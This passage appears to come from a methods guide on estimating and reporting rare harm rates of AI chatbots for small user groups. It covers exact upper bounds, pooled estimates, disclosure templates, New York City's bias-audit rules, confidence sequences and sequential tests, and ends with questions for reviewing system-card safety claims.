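That assumption is hard to defend. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people over their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability was zero for the original and 14% for the worst rewording.

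They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts, with an average of seven or eight in the smaller one. The test shows that the method can predict the worst case among new wordings of requests already in the sample, but teenagers' unseen messages will also include requests unlike any in it. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and leave changes in what people ask to later work.

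### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the developer will do with the number:

| Purpose | What to report | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that this group's rate is below a limit | Exact upper bound from the group's own cases | The cases are a random sample of the group |
| Make one decision for several small groups together | Merged rate with its exact bound | The merged sample matches the groups' real proportions |
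| Rank many groups or decide where to collect more data | Pooled estimate beside each group's own rate | The groups resemble each other, and a check on large groups supports this |
| Measure rare failures on a fixed set of prompts | Importance sampling estimate for those prompts | The unsafe version produces every important kind of harm often enough |

Merging groups gives a guarantee only for the merged group. Three equally common groups with 300 harm-free cases each have a combined upper bound of 0.33% on the harm rate. All the harm could fall on one group, so its rate could be three times as high, or 1.0%, the same bound its own 300 cases already gave. Merging therefore makes sense when the same remedy would apply to all three groups, but not for certifying each one.

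When the pooled and exact bounds disagree about whether a group passes, the developer should report the exact bound, even if the pooled bound would let the group pass, and treat the group's safety as unproven. In the opening example, with 9 harmful cases in 300, the pooled 95% upper bound is 2.6% and the exact one is 5.2%. With a limit of 3%, a developer using the pooled bound would certify a group whose observed rate equals the limit.

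## Reporting the result and updating it after release

The sentence "No harmful outputs were observed" can describe 10 clean cases or 10,000, although the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 26% for the first and 0.03% for the second. Kaur recommends that a laboratory that tests for a rare kind of harm with AdvBench's 520 prompts and finds none should report an upper bound of one in 174 instead of that sentence. The laboratory already has the numbers it needs to do this.

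### Wording the result

Suppose a safety report covers 20 groups and divides the 5% error probability equally among them. The entry for teenagers could read:

> Graders reviewed one response to each of 300 randomly chosen messages that teenagers sent in June and found none harmful. With 95% confidence, the harm rate for all teenagers' messages that month was at most 2.0%. The 95% confidence applies jointly to this bound and the bounds for the other 19 groups.

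For one group alone the bound would be 0.99%, so a reader who doesn't know the number of groups can't interpret the figure. If three responses were harmful, the entry could read:

> Graders marked 3 of 300 responses harmful, an estimated rate of 1.0%. The upper bound on the rate is 3.9%, with 95% confidence that this bound and those for the other 19 groups all hold. The three responses marked harmful went to three different users.

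For a group with very few cases:

> The sample contained 12 messages in Welsh, and graders marked none of the responses harmful. With so few cases, the upper bound on the harm rate is 39%, so this test does not show that the system is safe for Welsh speakers.

The developer should fix the cutoff for "too few" before the test. A natural choice is the number of clean cases the claim requires, which is 117 for a 5% limit and 20 groups. The cutoff should apply only to claims of safety. Two harmful responses among the 12 in Welsh would still have been a serious warning, because a group with a 1% harm rate would have two or more harmful responses in 12 only 0.6% of the time.

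### Kaur's template and the disclosure audit

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each model and kind of harm. The fields most useful for a small group are below, filled in for the teenagers' clean sample.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Dangerous advice to a teenager who asks in good faith |
| Trial unit | One message with one response |
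| Number of independent cases | 300 |
| Harmful cases, counted in the same unit | 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation between related cases | Not needed, because the messages are a random sample |
| Exact upper bound | 0.99% alone, 2.0% with the other 19 groups |
| Smallest rate the test could detect, set in advance | 0.54%, with 80% probability of at least one harmful case |
| Claim | The rate is below 5%, but not shown to be below 1% |

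The template has no field for the number of groups or the grader's error rates, but a report on a small group needs both. If the grader catches 90% of harmful responses, correcting for the ones it misses raises the 2.0% to 2.2%.

Another field is the rate at which the procedure finds harm in a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. If the same 300 messages drew no harmful responses from that model either, the clean result would not be evidence of safety. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the positive-control rate.

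In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine described how related the cases were. The documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the most recent is from May 2025, so the review does not cover 2026 system cards.

Reporting results for separate groups is often optional too. *Position* (2026) notes that the older model cards only recommend it, and proposes "Fairness Cards" for generative models, which require it. Fairness Cards also include refusal rates, which are useful because a chatbot that refused every question from a teenager would have a harm rate of zero for teenagers.

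### Leaving groups out, merging them and giving bare rates

Many reports avoid the problem of small groups by leaving them out. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen, for example, lets the user set a minimum group size. The omitted groups can add up to a large share of users, since forty groups of 0.5% each make up 20% if they don't overlap. Unless the report lists the omitted groups, readers can't tell whether a group is missing because it was small or because its result was bad.

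Merging small groups into "other" keeps their members in the total but hides differences between them. Suppose five languages have 300 cases each, and all nine harmful responses are in one of them. The merged rate is 0.6%, with an upper bound of 1.0%. The affected language has an observed rate of 3% and an upper bound of 5.2%.

Changing the categories between reports causes a similar difficulty. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists two such changes. Anthropic split a combined evaluation of self-harm and disordered eating in two, and merged its evaluations of child grooming and sexualization. A reader can compare the new figures with the old ones only by adding up the counts for the separate categories.

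Readers need the sample size to judge how much of a reported rate could be due to chance. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of violative requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. If each figure came from 300 independent responses, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. With 3,000 responses each, it would be 4.5 standard errors, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

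New York City's rules for automated hiring tools show how a law can handle small groups. Section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York*, in effect since May 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor also reports each category's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate.

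Under New York City's rules, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a category with less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. The city department that wrote the rules added this exception after public comments on an earlier draft (NYC DCWP, 2023).

The example in the rules shows why an exception makes sense. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the lowest in the table. If the tool selected one more of them, the ratio would be 0.90, the fourth highest of 14. The exact 95% interval for their selection rate runs from 18% to 67%.

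But the exception depends on a category's share of the data, when it should depend on the number of people in it. A second example in the rules has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and four women of the same category. Each group is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for both. The men get 1.00 and the women 0.67, and one person accounts for the difference. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 19,000.

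The duty to publish the count is the best part of the rule, because it lets readers compute the interval that section 5-301 doesn't require. A safety report could also publish the count for every group it excludes. If privacy rules forbid exact counts, it could publish the upper bound instead.

### Why repeated checks raise the error rate

Cases accumulate after release, so a bound that was too wide at first can become useful later. But an exact 95% bound has its stated error probability only if the developer chose the sample size in advance.

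For a group whose true harm rate is at the 1% threshold, extending a test once, from 299 cases to 473, raises the probability of a false certificate from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer recomputes the bound after every new case and certifies the group as soon as the bound falls below 1%, that probability reaches about 13% by 1,049 cases. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on testing driver-assistance systems, warns against this practice, called optional stopping, in which testers extend a test because it has not yet given the result they wanted.

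Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the outcome is common and the weekly batches are equal in size, a developer who tests the accumulated data at the 5% level every week and stops at the first alarm has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten weeks and about a 32% chance within fifty.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with the stated probability. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies

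P(p is in the interval at n) ≥ 95%, for each n

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(p is in the interval at n, for every n) ≥ 95%

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence interval only in that "for every n" has moved inside the probability. The developer can then look at the data as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

The simplest method is a union bound over looks. *BARS* (2026) gives look number t an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so the total error probability never exceeds δ, however long the developer keeps looking. Suppose the teenagers' cases arrive at 50 a week and none is harmful. At the sixth weekly look, with 300 cases, the error probability is 0.084% and the exact upper bound is 2.3%.

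A tighter method treats each candidate rate p as a bet. Before seeing any data, the developer chooses a beta distribution, with parameters a and b, as a guess at the harm rate. The distribution gives a probability to any sequence of outcomes, and M(p) is that probability divided by the probability of the same sequence at rate p:

M(p) = [B(k + a, n − k + b)/B(a, b)] / [pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

where B is the beta function and k is the number of harmful cases among n. The interval contains every p for which M(p) is below 1/δ, or 20 for 95% confidence. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes this rule in general form.

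To see why it works, let q be the guess's current probability that the next case is harmful. A harmful case multiplies M(p) by q/p, and a harmless one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is

p·(q/p) + (1 − p)·(1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

M(p) therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, because otherwise stopping at $20 would give an average fortune above $1. So the chance that the true rate ever drops out of the interval is at most 5%.

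The table uses a = 1 and b = 200, a guess centered near 0.5%, for a group whose cases accumulate after release.

| Cases so far | Harmful so far | Exact 95% interval, valid for one planned look | Confidence sequence, valid at every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 to 1.22% | 0 to 1.30% |
| 600 | 2 | 0.04% to 1.20% | 0.02% to 1.42% |
| 1,200 | 4 | 0.09% to 0.85% | 0.05% to 1.04% |
| 2,400 | 9 | 0.17% to 0.71% | 0.12% to 0.86% |

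Allowing unlimited looks raises the upper limit surprisingly little. With no harmful cases, the limit is 1 − (δb/(n + b))^(1/n), which falls below 1% at 409 cases, compared with 299 for a single planned look at a one-sided bound. For 20 groups at once, replacing δ with δ/20 gives an upper limit of 2.3% after 300 cases without harm, compared with 2.0% for the single look. Because the confidence level covers all the intervals at once, the developer can keep the upper limit of 1.30% from the first row when the second gives 1.42%.

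Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a closed formula for a wide class of data. For scores between 0 and 1, its half-width is

0.85·√((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n)

With 300 cases, this formula gives 11.7 percentage points. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it ignores the variance, so it is useless for rare harm. Howard and colleagues recommend such formulas only where simplicity is vital, and also give sequences that adapt to the variance. They stress that every sequence must be tuned, because a bound that is tight near 100 cases will be looser near 100,000. The tuning parameter in the table is b.

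The betting method also assumes that the rate stays constant. If a chatbot's harm rate is 0.2% over 2,400 messages and then jumps to 4%, the next 50 messages will add only about two harmful cases to the five or so already found, and the interval will hardly move. A developer who wants to catch sudden changes should run a second sequence that restarts at each update.

### Sequential tests

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, an older method, to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They report that when the capability is absent, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

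The test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two rates fixed in advance. For example, the threshold might be 1% and the acceptable rate 0.1%. The developer starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) for each harmless case, and divides it by ten for each harmful case. The group passes when the ratio reaches 20. By the gambler's argument, a group at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

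A group with no harmful cases passes after 332 cases, and each harmful case adds about 254 more. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 445 cases on average. A fixed plan with a 99% chance of passing such a group takes 773, so the saving is about 40%, in line with the reported figure. If harmful cases keep appearing, testing could go on forever, so Wald's test also has a lower limit at which the developer gives up.

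The ratio test's result depends heavily on the choice of acceptable rate. A group with a true rate of 0.5% is well below the threshold, but its ratio tends to fall over time, so the group will usually fail the test. The confidence sequence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single alternative rate. It seems the better default for a small group whose rate the developer can't predict, while the ratio test suits a yes-or-no decision about a harm that should be almost absent.

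### Counting cases from an earlier version

Most systems change before a small group has supplied thousands of cases. Old cases still count toward the estimate if the group's messages, the graders and everything that affects the response (including the model, system prompt, safety filters and sampling settings) have stayed the same.

After a change to the model, combining old cases with new ones can hide the harm the developer is looking for. Suppose the old version had no harmful cases in 3,000 and the new one has three in 300. The upper bound on the harm rate is 0.23% for the combined data but 2.6% for the new version alone. Testing for a difference between versions doesn't make combining them safe, because a test with only 300 new cases would usually miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

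Similar overall results do not justify merging data from different versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like its earlier models on safety prompts in general, but with some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed these regressions. Cases from before the updates would overstate the later harm rate on claude.ai, and cases from after them might understate the rate wherever the model runs with a different prompt.

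The developer can still use old data, without weakening the guarantee, to choose the guess for a new confidence sequence. If the old rate was about 0.1%, the developer could set b to 1,000 instead of 200. After 300 clean cases from the new version, the upper limit would then be 1.08% instead of 1.30%. But if the new version was worse and produced three harmful cases in 300, the limit would be 4.5% instead of 3.6%. A wrong guess widens the interval without weakening the 95% guarantee, whereas a wrong assumption in a pooled estimate can make the interval miss the true rate.

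### Questions for a reviewer

Someone judging a claim about a small group can ask:

1. Who or what belongs to the group, and how did the developer identify them?
2. Are the cases a random sample of the group's real use, or prompts chosen or written for the test?
3. How many cases were harmful, out of how many, and in what unit?
4. How many separate prompts or users did the cases come from?
5. What is the upper bound, and for how many groups does it hold at once?
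6. How often does the grader miss harm or raise false alarms in this group?
7. Did the developer fix the groups and the stopping rule before seeing results?
8. Which version and system prompt does the result describe?

In a safety overview accompanying the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that the model applies age-appropriate safety boundaries "more consistently for users under 18". The group and the model are clear, and the context suggests a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The statement includes no count, unit or bound, so a reviewer would have to look for those in the card itself.

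The failure count is the most important number to report. A claim that GPT-6 Astra performs "more consistently" than GPT-5.6 Sol would be literally true if Astra had failed in 3 of 300 cases and Sol in 6 of 300. But even if the two models had equal failure rates, Astra would have three or fewer of the nine failures about 25% of the time.

The second question matters almost as much. The same paragraph of the overview describes challenging requests drawn from production and human red-teaming. If the result for under-18s rests on similar requests, it measures performance on hard cases, and the harm rate in teenagers' ordinary messages could be much lower. The reviewer should also ask about refusals, because OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals overall, but the statement about users under 18 doesn't mention them.

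On September 9, six days after publication, OpenAI updated the card's alignment section to caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Without a count and an upper bound, the statement about under-18s is evidence that OpenAI's own measure improved, but it does not bound how often teenagers receive a harmful response.
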